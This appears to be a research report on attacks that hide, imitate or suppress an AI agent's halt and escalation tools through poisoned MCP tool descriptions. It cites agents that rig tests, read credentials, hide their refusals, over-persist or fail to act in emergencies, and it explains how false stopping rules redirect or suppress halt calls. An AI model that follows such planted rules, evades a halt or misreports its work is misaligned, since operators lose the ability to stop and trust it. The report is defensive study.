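# Attacks that hide or imitate an AI agent's halt tool, and the defences against them

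## How an agent gets its tools and what a halt tool does

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that it can act as well as write. The program sends the model a goal from the operator and a list of tools, which are functions such as reading a file or sending an email. The model responds with text or a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model for another response. An agent can go through dozens of these rounds without anyone watching each one.

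Some developers give an agent a halt tool, which it can call to end its own run. An escalation tool hands a decision or a problem to a human, and together the two are the agent's control tools. Like any other tool, each reaches the model as a name and a short description that another program supplies. An agent often takes tools from several such programs at once. If one of them is hostile, its text also reaches the model and might keep the agent from stopping.

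### The loop and the program around it

Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* says, "The model never runs anything." The model emits a request that names a tool and its arguments. The harness, the ordinary program code around the model, executes the request and returns the result as another message. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, explains that a model's output becomes an action only when the program executes it, so the program is also a place where somebody can impose a halt.

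How a run ends on its own depends on the harness. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build agents on its Claude models, describes a loop that ends as soon as the model replies with text and no tool request. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents in a stricter harness they built, where a single text reply does not end the run. To stop cleanly, the agent has to call a tool named task_complete or, in some runs, one named escalate_to_human. Otherwise it continues until it has used 80 steps or sent three text-only replies in a row. Even in Anthropic's loop, a halt tool could do things that a text-only reply does not, such as recording the reason for stopping or freezing a payment queue.

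The host is the application that runs the agent, connects it to outside tools and routes its calls. Claude Code and Visual Studio Code are hosts. A server is a separate program that offers tools, either from the same machine or over the internet.

### How MCP lists and calls tools

Hosts and servers commonly communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Hundreds of MCP servers were available by early 2026, according to *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to systems that use the protocol.

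A host uses two MCP messages to find and call a halt tool. It sends `tools/list` to get a definition of each tool on a server, which includes a name, a plain-language description, an input schema and a few optional fields. It sends `tools/call` with a tool's name and arguments to run that tool and get a result, often in plain text. Whoever runs the server writes the full text of these definitions and can change it while an agent is working.

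The *Tools* section of the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the situation. The specification also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. This helps against calls the agent should not make, but not when the agent never makes a halt call, because no approval prompt appears.

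In a hypothetical example, a company runs an agent that reconciles invoices. The agent matches each supplier's invoice to an order and a payment, and marks the invoice as approved when all three agree. The host connects the agent to three servers.

- The operator's own control server offers `halt_task`, which signals the harness to end the run, and `escalate_to_human`, which opens a ticket and pauses the work until somebody answers.
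- A file server holds the invoices and the ledger.
- A notes server from a third party lets the agent keep a running memo. Somebody installed it because it was handy, and nobody checked who maintains it.

An agent halfway through a month's invoices might find that forty of them, all from one supplier, list a new bank account number. It should then stop, or at least ask about the change.

### Why every server's text ends up in one place

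MCP is designed to keep servers apart. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host opens a separate connection to each server, and servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" one another. Under this design, the notes server cannot open the invoices or read what the control server publishes.

Although the servers are kept separate from one another, the model receives all their tools together. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host fetches the tools of all connected servers and combines them into "a unified tool registry" for the model. The sample code there loops over the servers, adds each one's tools to a single list and registers that list with the conversation. The tool definitions then enter the model's context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces a reply, including the operator's instructions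 and the history of the run. The notes server cannot read the description of `halt_task`, but the model reads that description along with those of the notes server's tools. Unless the host labels each entry with its source, the model has little to indicate which server supplied it.

In *MCP-DPT*, a survey of where defences belong in MCP systems, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) stress that names, descriptions and schemas shape the agent's choice of tool and arguments before any tool runs. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) adds that a malicious tool can change how the agent uses a harmless one, even if the agent never invokes the malicious tool. The notes server can therefore affect the invoice agent on a day when the agent takes no notes.

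Not every host shows the model all the available tools. The protocol's own documentation leaves the handling of context to the application and suggests that hosts with many servers let the model discover tools progressively. Shen and colleagues' claim that the specification requires a host to present all available tools to the model therefore seems too strong. Showing fewer tools saves space in the prompt. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the prompt grows with the conversation while the context window, the most text a model can take in and produce in one call, has a fixed size. To save this space, hosts use tool retrieval, which shows the model only the few tools whose descriptions best match the current request. Retrieval limits how much hostile text the model sees at once, but it may also leave out the halt tool.

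### Four ways to stop an agent

The invoice agent can stop by calling a halt tool, by calling an escalation tool or by following a stop request (a message in which the operator tells it to stop), or the harness can end the run. These differ in how much they depend on the model. A hostile tool definition is text for the model to read, so how much it can affect each of them also varies widely.

| Way to stop | What decides | What carries it out | Can a hostile tool definition reach it? |
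|---|---|---|---|
| Halt tool | The model | The host routes the call and the control server acts on it | Yes, the model reads the definition before it decides |
| Escalation tool | The model | The host routes the call and a person answers | Yes, for the same reason |
| Stop request | The operator | The model or the host, depending on the design | Only if the model has to interpret the request |
| Harness ends the run | A limit in the code, or a person with access to the controls | The harness | Not through text alone |

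Typing "stop" has the same effect as pressing a stop button if the host cancels the run when the message arrives. If the host only adds the message to the conversation, the model has to act on it, and the message is just more text in the same context as the notes server's definition.

A turn counter in the harness does not depend on tool descriptions, so no wording in them can stop it from counting. But developers have to turn on the limit themselves. Anthropic lets them cap a run by number of turns or by cost, and neither cap is set by default. A cap also takes no account of what the agent finds. With a cap of 200 turns, the invoice run would end at turn 200 whether the agent found the odd bank account at turn 30 or never found it.

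### Who the attacker is

What follows assumes that the operator is honest and that the agent is too, meaning it would stop if it judged that it should and its tools worked. This excludes the much discussed problem of models that resist being shut down. Perez reviews experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The invoice agent does not tend to resist shutdown.

The attacker controls one connected server, the notes server. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) assumes nearly the same attacker and treats it as a routine risk of installing a third-party server of uncertain origin. The server may have been malicious from the start, or somebody may have broken into it later. The attacker can write and change the notes server's tool definitions and answer any call the host sends to that server with any text.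 It cannot alter the model or the host's code, and it cannot read or impersonate the other servers' connections. Hostile text inside the invoices would also be a danger, but it comes through a different channel and a different party controls it.

The term "tool shadowing" is used for two different attacks, and it is often unclear which one is meant. Shen and colleagues list them separately. In MCP-13, a tool's name or description imitates a trusted tool's so that it receives the trusted tool's calls. In MCP-14, text from one server changes how the agent uses another server's tool, though the agent still calls the genuine tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* uses the term in the second sense. This report does the same, and calls a look-alike tool an imitation. The difference matters for defence because a rule reserving the name `halt_task` would block an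 imitation with that exact name, but not a notes tool whose description discourages halting.

### The chain a halt call must pass

Return to the agent with its forty invoices. For `halt_task` to do its job, the tool's definition has to be in the model's context at that moment. The model has to choose it. The host has to route the call to the operator's control server. And the work has to end once the control server has the call. Write v, c, r and e for the probabilities of these steps, each one conditional on the steps before it having gone right. The probability p that a needed halt succeeds is then

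p = v × c × r × e

This is the chain rule of probability, which does not assume that the steps are independent. The term c is the probability that the model calls the halt tool, given that it can see the tool.

Visibility (v) fails when tool retrieval leaves `halt_task` off the short list. Choice (c) fails when the model reads the definition but keeps working, or calls a look-alike with a slightly different name. Routing (r) fails when the model calls the right name but the host sends the call to the wrong server. This can happen because MCP tool names are expected to be unique only within a single server. The last term can fail even when the call reaches the right server, because an MCP tool result goes back to the model as content and does not by itself end the loop. The control server therefore needs another way to end the run. Perez notes that tasks already scheduled and instructions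 already sent can outlast the loop. For example, halting the invoice agent does not recall approvals it has already sent to the bank.

Take some invented numbers. With no attacker and a short tool list, the model always sees the halt tool, calls it in 80% of the cases where it should, and the rest works:

p = 1 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.8

Now suppose a crowded catalogue leaves the halt tool in view only a quarter of the time:

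p = 0.25 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.2

The model hasn't changed, but three quarters of the successful halts are gone. A better model could not make up the loss, because with v at 0.25, even a perfect c gives only p = 0.25. The product can never exceed its smallest term, so a defence that perfects one step helps little while another step stays weak.

Retries help less than they would if each attempt were independent. Three independent attempts, each with p = 0.2, would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because the same hostile definition can be in the context at every turn, and a retriever that misses the halt tool once will probably miss it again for a similar request. Multiplying figures from separate experiments is also unreliable. A value of c from a test with five tools may not hold in a catalogue of five hundred,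 where the halt tool competes with more tools even when it is in the model's context.

Knowing p does not tell us whether anyone learns the truth about the stop. A run can end without any report reaching the operator, which is a nuisance. It can also continue while a tool result states that it has ended. This false confirmation is worse than an open failure, because an operator who sees an error will try something else but may leave the run unattended after seeing "stopped". MCP lets a server declare a schema for its results, and the host can check a result against it, but this checks only the result's form, not whether the run has ended.

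### What stands in for direct evidence

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that attacks a halt tool in any of these ways. A general search of preprints on tool shadowing in October 2026 found none, though it may have missed some. The estimates therefore have to come from related work. Tests such as those of Chen and colleagues measure how often agents use a genuine escalation tool when no attacker is present, and security researchers have attacked ordinary tools, such as email tools, through the same kind of definitions.

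Applying the results of those attacks to `halt_task` assumes that the model and the host treat a halt tool like any other entry in the list. Under MCP the host does so by default, because tool definitions have no special category for control tools. That the model does so is a guess. Developers may have trained some models to take stopping more seriously than sending an email, and the attacks would then work less well. However, an attack on a halt tool is harder to notice. People notice within a day when an email tool misbehaves, but a halt tool may go months without a call, and a missing halt looks exactly like an agent that saw no reason to stop. Telling those two apart requires a baseline for c, the rate at which an agent stops without interference.

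## Whether agents use a halt tool when nobody interferes

The best figures for c come from coding agents that meet a fault they cannot repair. Chen and colleagues took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python repositories and broke the environment in twelve ways. Six of the faults, such as a read-only source folder, leave the agent stuck until it gets outside help. Three block the tests but still allow useful edits, two clear on a retry, and in the last case the reported bug is already gone.

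Eight models did the tasks with and without `escalate_to_human`, which gave 9,684 pairs of runs matched by model, task and fault. The tool came with an instruction to use it for infrastructure problems the agent could not solve, so the experiment measures their combined effect. Agents without the tool could still stop honestly by calling `task_complete` and marking the repair as unverified.

The researchers measured over-persistence by counting the valid tool calls an agent made after it had seen enough to know it was stuck. When the agent lacked permission to write to the source files, it reached that point once a write had been refused and it had either seen evidence that another user owned the files or tried to change their permissions and been refused. A program found this step in each run from the recorded commands and outputs, then counted the calls that followed.

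Under the six lasting faults, agents without the escalation tool reached this point in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 calls on average, and about a third of the runs reached the 80-step limit. The tool cut the extra calls to 17.5 and the share of runs that hit the limit to under 7%. It also cut extra calls for two OpenAI models that always stopped before the limit even without the tool, from 10.4 to 1.6 for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 11.1 to 4.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents without the tool used the extra calls to guess passwords, read protected credentials or rig the tests. With the tool, the share of runs with such calls fell from 3.89% to 0.68%.

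These averages hide large differences between models under the lasting faults.

| Model | Runs that escalated, with the tool | Runs that hit a limit, without the tool | Runs that hit a limit, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.7% | 40.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 48.8% | 12.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.0% | 87.1% | 13.8% |
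| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9% | 90.4% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 49.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.7% | 0.6% | 0% |

The first column comes closest to measuring c for a control tool, and its values range from about 20% to 94%. An agent with a low value is not necessarily out of control. Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely escalates because it tends to call `task_complete` instead and report that it verified nothing. When Chen and colleagues had the harness repeat the errors this model had already encountered and offer a half-filled ticket, its escalation rate on a separate set of tasks rose from 16.3% to 42.5%.

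The runs without the tool also give a rough idea of what an attacker could gain by hiding it. Kimi K2.5 would hit the limit in 87% of runs instead of 14%, while Terra would still stop by other means. The comparison isn't exact, because those runs lacked the instruction as well as the tool. An agent that has been told about a tool but can't find it might report that it is missing.

A refused write is also an obvious sign of a problem, whereas the invoice agent with forty changed bank accounts gets no error message, only records that disagree. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, where one version of each task was safe to carry out and the other contained a reason to refuse or ask. There was no dedicated halt tool, so to abstain the agent had to hold back and explain why in its final message. The models acted correctly on 80.6% of the safe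 versions and abstained correctly on 59.1% of the others. Conflicting evidence was the hardest kind of case. On average, the models got both versions right in 28% of those pairs, compared with 67% of the pairs where the agent lacked a tool it needed. The invoice agent also faces conflicting evidence, so its c is probably well below Terra's 93.7%.

### Seeing the problem and carrying on

Agents could fail to stop because they misread their situation. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* with a broken search tool that returned paragraphs about unrelated questions. Each agent had eight actions to answer a question that required two facts. The researchers asked the model whether each result was useful or useless, on a copy of the conversation so that asking could not affect the run.

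The models called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but they kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions. It answered only one of them when left alone, but got 114 right when the researchers made it answer at that point.

Agents end these runs with `finish`, which submits an answer. The runs therefore test the decision whether to give up on something that isn't working, though not the use of a halt tool in the strict sense.

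Zhang and colleagues also examined what makes the agents stop, since an agent that always answers at step five can appear to be weighing evidence. They compared runs at the same step. In one group every result so far had been useless, and in the other the latest result was useless but an earlier one had helped. An agent that stops because useless results accumulate should answer more often in the first group. Without added prompts, all four open-weight models they tested answered less often in that group.

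| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Permission to answer from memory | Qwen3-8B stopped earlier whatever the results were. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed. |
| A stated budget with a counter | These three smaller models answered mostly on the last action, and waited longer when the budget doubled. Qwen3-32B answered earlier, but mostly by step count. |
| A stopping rule written in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it in part. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of the results. |
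| A price for each call | The three smaller models still waited for the deadline. Qwen3-32B followed the evidence in part, and Haiku answered almost every question regardless of it. |
| A running count of useless results | The three smaller models did not stop on the count. |
| The harness allows only `finish` after five useless results | All four open-weight models stopped on the evidence, and their success with a broken tool rose. |

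The design of the experiment partly guarantees the result in the last row, because the harness makes the decision. The threshold of five also suits this experiment, where tools that recover do so within three failures. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have taken effect.

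An agent that already knows something is wrong may carry on anyway, so an attacker's tool description doesn't have to convince it that nothing is wrong. Neither study measured how much a small push to carry on adds to this tendency.

### How much the wording matters

Some agents quit much more often when the operator explains when to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and serious risks, such as moving money or unlocking a door. One prompt told the agent only that it could quit. Another listed situations in which it had to quit, such as when it could not rule out harm. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 34% of tasks under the first prompt and 72% under the second. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.69% to 11.81%, and Llama 3.1 8B's stayed near zero under both.

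GPT-5 may have quit rarely because it found safe ways to continue where other models needed to leave. It had the highest safety score of the 12 models before anyone offered it a way to quit. A quit rate is a value of c only if every task called for quitting, and nobody had established that for these tasks.

The coding tasks in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) have tests that contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. When agents could instead end the run by submitting a phrase that flags the task for a human, the cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but changed much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

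*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) found that how often models leave an ordinary chat depends on the model, the wording and whether the exit is a tool, a phrase or a direct question. One drawback it lists for the exit tool is that models can forget it in long conversations. An agent halfway through a month of invoices also has a long context, but nobody seems to have measured how the rate of halt tool calls changes over a run of that length.

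These findings matter for how an operator sets up `halt_task`. If the operator connects the control server but doesn't mention it in the agent's instructions, the agent has little more than the bare option, and c could be far below the figures from Chen and colleagues. None of these studies tests stop requests from the operator, but *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) does.

### The cost of stopping too readily

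An operator could push c towards 1 by telling the agent to halt at the first sign of trouble, but people would then spend their day answering needless tickets. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, one of the temporary faults made the coding environment fail twice and then recover. In ten of the 816 runs with the escalation tool, the agent gave up after those two failures and handed over an empty patch, although the environment was by then ready to accept further calls. Nine of those ten runs were Terra's.

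Across both temporary faults, Terra's repair success fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. The drop did not meet the paper's strict threshold for significance, and the nine handoffs can't explain all of it, because Terra also did worse under the other temporary fault, where a single Git command fails. Averaged across all eight models, success changed by about one percentage point or less for each fault, so the overall harm looks small, though it fell mostly on Terra, the model quickest to escalate.

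The problem is larger with tools for asking questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five necessary facts in each of 300 coding and database tasks and gave agents an `ask_human` tool that would supply them. On database tasks, recall, the share of these facts that an agent asked about, was 14% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 61% for Claude Opus 4.6. On software tasks, Opus had a recall of only 35%, and about three quarters of its questions were irrelevant.

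Recall and precision can improve together, as they did when Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for relevant questions that covered the gaps. The right balance for a halt tool depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An unnecessary pause in an invoice run wastes somebody's morning, but a missed one could let forty payments go to a thief's account, and that money may never be recovered.

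### What a missing call can tell an investigator

Suppose a run needed an escalation and the log shows no call. If the notes server suppresses every such call, the call is certain to be missing under attack. Without interference, it is missing with probability 1 − c, where c is the agent's escalation rate. A missing call therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 1/(1 − c). At Terra's escalation rate this factor is about 16, which would raise a 1% probability of attack to about 14%. At Qwen3-Coder 30B's rate it is about 1.2, which would raise 1% to 1.2%.

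Even this assumes that the investigator knows the run needed an escalation, and usually nobody knows that. If one run in twenty needs one (an invented figure), an agent with Terra's rate makes no call in 95% of its runs even with no attacker. The absence of calls is more informative over many runs. In a hundred independent runs, that agent would have a less than 1% chance of making no calls, so a lack of calls would be worth investigating. An agent with Qwen's rate would have a 37% chance of making none.

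Better logs can settle some of these cases. At every turn, the host should record the list of tools it sent to the model and the server behind each definition. For every call, it should record which server received the request and what it returned. If `halt_task` is missing from the list, the agent could not choose it. If the notes server answered a call to `halt_task`, the agent chose correctly and the routing failed. The harness also needs to log when the run actually ended.

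Even without an attacker, an agent's own account is not a reliable guide to whether it held back. In 17.8% of runs on tasks where Liu and colleagues' agents should have abstained, the agent avoided the harmful action but never said that it had declined. In another 2.6%, the agent went ahead or delivered the result and then claimed to have held back.

A log is hardest to interpret when it shows that the agent could see the genuine halt tool but didn't call it. The cause could be a hostile description or the agent's ordinary tendency to continue. To find out which, the operator can put a clear reason to halt in a test copy of the invoice job and run it repeatedly with and without the notes server connected. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) recommends measuring escalation before deployment because it differs from model to model, and the same runs could also provide that measurement.

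The number of runs needed to detect a drop in halt-tool calls depends on the baseline call rate. Suppose the notes server halves that rate, and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, the operator needs roughly a dozen runs with the server and a dozen without for an agent with Terra's baseline rate, and about 200 of each for one with Qwen3-Coder 30B's.

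## How one tool's description can change the use of another

The notes server can change how the invoice agent uses `halt_task` even if the agent never calls that server, because the model reads the server's tool descriptions alongside the definition of `halt_task`. One of those descriptions might explain how to save a note and then add a false rule about when the agent may stop. The model would have that rule in its context before it sees the first invoice and at every later turn. If the model accepts the rule, it will apply it when deciding whether to call `halt_task`.

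Tool poisoning means placing instructions to the model inside a tool definition. The false rule about stopping is also tool shadowing, because it changes how the model uses another server's tool.

### The 2025 disclosures

Both terms come from *MCP Security Notification*, which Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. They attacked Cursor, a coding agent that acts as an MCP host. In their first experiment, a malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained an instruction to read private files and pass their contents as an extra argument. The agent did so, and the server received the user's configuration file and login keys. Cursor had asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog hid most of the call's contents.

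The second experiment more closely resembles an attack on a halt tool. This time Cursor was also connected to a trusted server with an email tool, and the description of the adding tool contained a false rule about where emails had to go. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the email to the attacker's address. The attack did not require the agent to call the adding tool. The only sign in the log that the recipient had changed was the address in the email call.

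Later that month the security firm Trail of Bits gave the weakness another name, "line jumping". MCP's safety design relies on the user's consent before a tool runs, but a description can influence the model as soon as the host loads it. *Jumping the line* explains that an approval prompt at the time of a call comes too late to keep the description from reaching the model. The separation between servers doesn't help either, because the model carries the instruction from one server to another. In the firm's test, a poisoned description caused several hosts, including Claude Desktop, to add a harmful command to work they did with other tools.

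Trail of Bits also listed some effects it had not tested, including an agent that filters out security alerts. As with a missing halt, the operator would never hear about the problem.

### Why a model follows a description

A tool description is meant to guide the model on when to use the tool and what to put in each argument, so a model that ignored descriptions would be bad at using tools. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) measured how far models trust these descriptions by placing the same malicious text in different parts of the conversation, using 98 attack cases and ten open-weight models.

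For the five models whose developers advertise tool use as a main goal of training, the text succeeded 53.3% of the time in a tool's description and 6.7% in a tool's output. Nine of the ten models followed the text more often in a description than in an output. For all the models combined, the text succeeded more often in a user message than in a description, by an average of 11.6 points for the five trained on tools and 35.8 points for the general-purpose models. Training a model to use tools well may therefore also make it easier to mislead through them, although a comparison of different models can't establish the cause.

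### Tests in working applications

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* repeated the email attack in Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop. The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first three, and only Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Desktop, which did not support the other two. They ran each of the ten combinations five times.

The attack succeeded in most settings in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. The one reported failure was with GPT-4o in Windsurf. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call and displayed a message about its usage policy, and sometimes displayed the message but made the call anyway. By default, every host except Cline hid the call's details, so a user saw only that an email had been sent.

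The researchers present these runs as proof that the attack is feasible, but there are too few runs to show how often it works. Even five successes in five runs would be compatible with a true success rate just under 50%.

A model may recognise a hostile tool description and still follow it. In related tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the planted instructions as abnormal in its displayed reasoning, then followed them. The search agents in the previous section similarly called results useless and went on searching.

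### How often hostile descriptions work

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a larger test from 353 real tools on 45 public MCP servers. In each case they added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine tools, gave the model a harmless request and recorded the call it produced. The attack counted as a success only if the model used a genuine tool to follow the instructions in the poisoned tool's description. The paper reports 1,348 cases, although its breakdown adds up to 1,497.

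The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, using models from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%, and Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off was the least, at 5.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases. More capable models were often more vulnerable. The success rate against Qwen3-32B, for instance, rose from 23.7% to 58.5% when the researchers turned its reasoning mode on.

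The most successful attacks changed an argument in a call that the user wanted, as in the email example, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that got the model to make a different call succeeded 26.7% or 36.7% of the time, depending on the kind of request that triggered them.

Wang and colleagues wrote their attacks with some help from language models but did not tune them against a target. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the tuning and tested the resulting attacks on 12 model settings, again with older models. The attacks' success rate rose by more than ten percentage points in eight of the 12. For o1-mini, it rose from 59.5% to 82.9%.

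Their highest figure, 84.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo, deserves some caution because they report 48.2% for the original attacks on that model, whereas Wang and colleagues measured between 1% and 7% for the same type of attack. The two papers' figures for o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 are much closer.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested newer models in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. In July 2026 they ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, using eleven frameworks for building agents and one direct connection to the models. The tools actually ran, and a server standing in for the attacker's recorded what it received. The overall success rate was 22.9%, but it varied greatly between models.

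| Model | Attack success, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newest models no longer fit the pattern in which more capable models are easier to fool. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those cases it described the text as an attack and then made the harmful call. Mistral's models still fit the pattern, with a small recent model fooled 34.3% of the time and a much larger one 43.7%.

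Only one of the 45 scenarios is labelled as shadowing. It succeeded in 13.9% of runs overall, and in about half of the runs in smolagents, a framework that presents tools to the model as Python code.

These rates depend on the test as much as on the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.9% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark and 3.6% in this one. The two studies used different attack texts, tasks and scoring, and perhaps different versions of the model. An operator can't assume that either number describes the invoice agent.

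### Redirecting a halt call

A hostile description could change where a call to a control tool goes or what it contains. The invoice agent's `escalate_to_human` might take a queue name and an urgency level. A false rule in another tool's description could then lead the agent to file its ticket in a queue that nobody reads, or to mark forty changed bank accounts as low urgency. If `halt_task` took an argument for how much of the work to stop, the agent might stop one step and leave the run going. The description could also lead the agent to call a look-alike tool instead of the real one.

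The published results on altered arguments apply most directly here. In both the email attack and the redirected escalation, the agent does what somebody wanted but gets one detail wrong. There is good evidence that this kind of attack can work, at least for models up to 2025.

Redirection also leaves evidence, because the host's log records the call with the wrong queue or scope. An operator can prevent much redirection through tool design. If `halt_task` takes no arguments and always ends the whole run, a hostile description has no argument to corrupt. The control server can also choose a ticket's queue, so that the agent doesn't have to supply it. The agent would still write the summary of the problem, which a hostile description could distort.

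### Suppressing a halt call

In a suppression attack, the agent never calls the halt tool. In the first section's notation, the attack lowers c, the probability that the model calls a halt tool it can see. The attacker would have to use the description to persuade the model that stopping is unnecessary, that the halt tool is unavailable, or that the agent is not yet allowed to use it.

These false beliefs differ in how easily an operator can counter them. The operator can have the harness report at every turn whether `halt_task` is available, although the model would then have two conflicting texts to choose between. A false belief about permission resembles the attacks tested by Wang and colleagues, many of which worked by inventing a condition that the agent had to meet before using a trusted tool. The operator can counter this belief with an explicit rule that halting never needs preparation.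 The belief that stopping is unnecessary is the hardest to rule out, because it concerns the agent's judgement of the situation. It also reinforces agents' existing tendency to carry on.

Most safeguards for agents examine tool calls. A user approves a call, a filter compares it with a list of permitted actions, or a monitor checks whether it fits the request. If the notes server suppresses a halt, there is no unusual call to examine, and the log shows the agent approving invoices as usual. The hostile description may be the only direct evidence, and it survives only if the host kept a copy of what it sent to the model. The model's reasoning might mention the false rule, but in Invariant Labs' experiment the agent said nothing about its change of recipient.

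### Why the attack rates do not carry over

Nearly all the rates above count calls that an agent should not have made, so an agent that ignores the poisoned description and finishes its task counts as having resisted the attack. This scoring does not work for a halt tool. When an agent finishes its task, the attack may have kept it from halting, or it may never have intended to halt.

The test runs proposed in the previous section, with and without the notes server connected, would give a fairer measurement. Write c₀ for the halt rate without the hostile description and c₁ for the rate with it. The share of halts that the description suppressed is then

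s = 1 − c₁/c₀

Suppose an agent halts in 80 out of 100 runs where it should, but in only 60 out of 100 once the notes server is connected. The server's tool description has suppressed a quarter of the halts. Counting every run without a halt as a successful attack would give a success rate of 40%, but the agent would have failed to halt in half of those runs anyway.

It is hard to guess whether s would be higher or lower than the published rates. The attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study mostly try to steal secrets, which a model can learn to recognise. A false statement about when to stop need not mention secrets, files or outside addresses, so it might not trigger the refusals that protect Opus 4.8. But the operator's instructions about halting are in the same context and contradict the false rule. That may help, though an explicit instruction did not help the user who named a recipient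 for an email.

Timing is another difference. According to *SEAL* (2026), a paper on attacks that persist over longer runs, most studies of tool poisoning test a single round. The invoice agent might need to halt after thirty rounds, when the description is far back in its context. By then, the description's influence could have faded, or the agent could have based earlier decisions on it.

### Agents persuaded not to send help

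The closest measurement of suppression comes from *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026), which simulates an emergency control room. It gives agents tools for dispatching responders, sending public alerts, looking up citizens' records and escalating to a human, and tests them on 190 scenarios built from real emergency calls and disaster messages. In 38 scenarios, an attacker's text is meant to stop the agent from responding to a genuine emergency. In another 74, it is meant to provoke a harmful action, such as a false alert. The remaining 78 contain no attack.

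The benchmark counts an agent as under-reacting if it neither takes the necessary action nor escalates adequately. The 38 suppression scenarios are therefore fairly close to the halt-tool problem. The agent has a reason to use a tool and can use it, but an attacker's text argues against using it.

Without any defence, the success rate across all kinds of attack was 2.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and zero against GPT-5. The rates for the two Claude models understate the risk from suppression, because all seven successes in the study, with and without defences, were suppression attacks. Haiku's 2.7% is three successes in 112 attacks, but all three were among the 38 suppression scenarios, so the rate for suppression alone is about 8%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%.

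The other two models were tested on a sample of only 45 scenarios. GPT-5's result of zero is based on as few as 12 attacks, because the cloud provider's content filter blocked many of the others before they reached the model.

In SentryBench, the hostile text arrives in incident reports and tool results, never in tool definitions. Syed and Yasaei's results suggest that the same text would work better in a definition. But in the tests in Cursor and the other hosts, fake error messages worked more often than poisoned descriptions. And when Wang and colleagues moved attack texts written for tool outputs into descriptions, the texts succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. The 8% is evidence that an attacker can sometimes persuade an agent not to act, but it can't be used to estimate how often a poisoned definition would succeed.

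Yusuf and colleagues also tested a defensive prompt that told the agent to hold back and escalate when in doubt. The prompt changed attack success by at most 3.7 points, but with it the agent failed to take necessary action in a much larger share of urgent cases where there was no attack.

| Model | Failed to act, no defence | Failed to act, told to be cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 65.0% |
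| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 100% |
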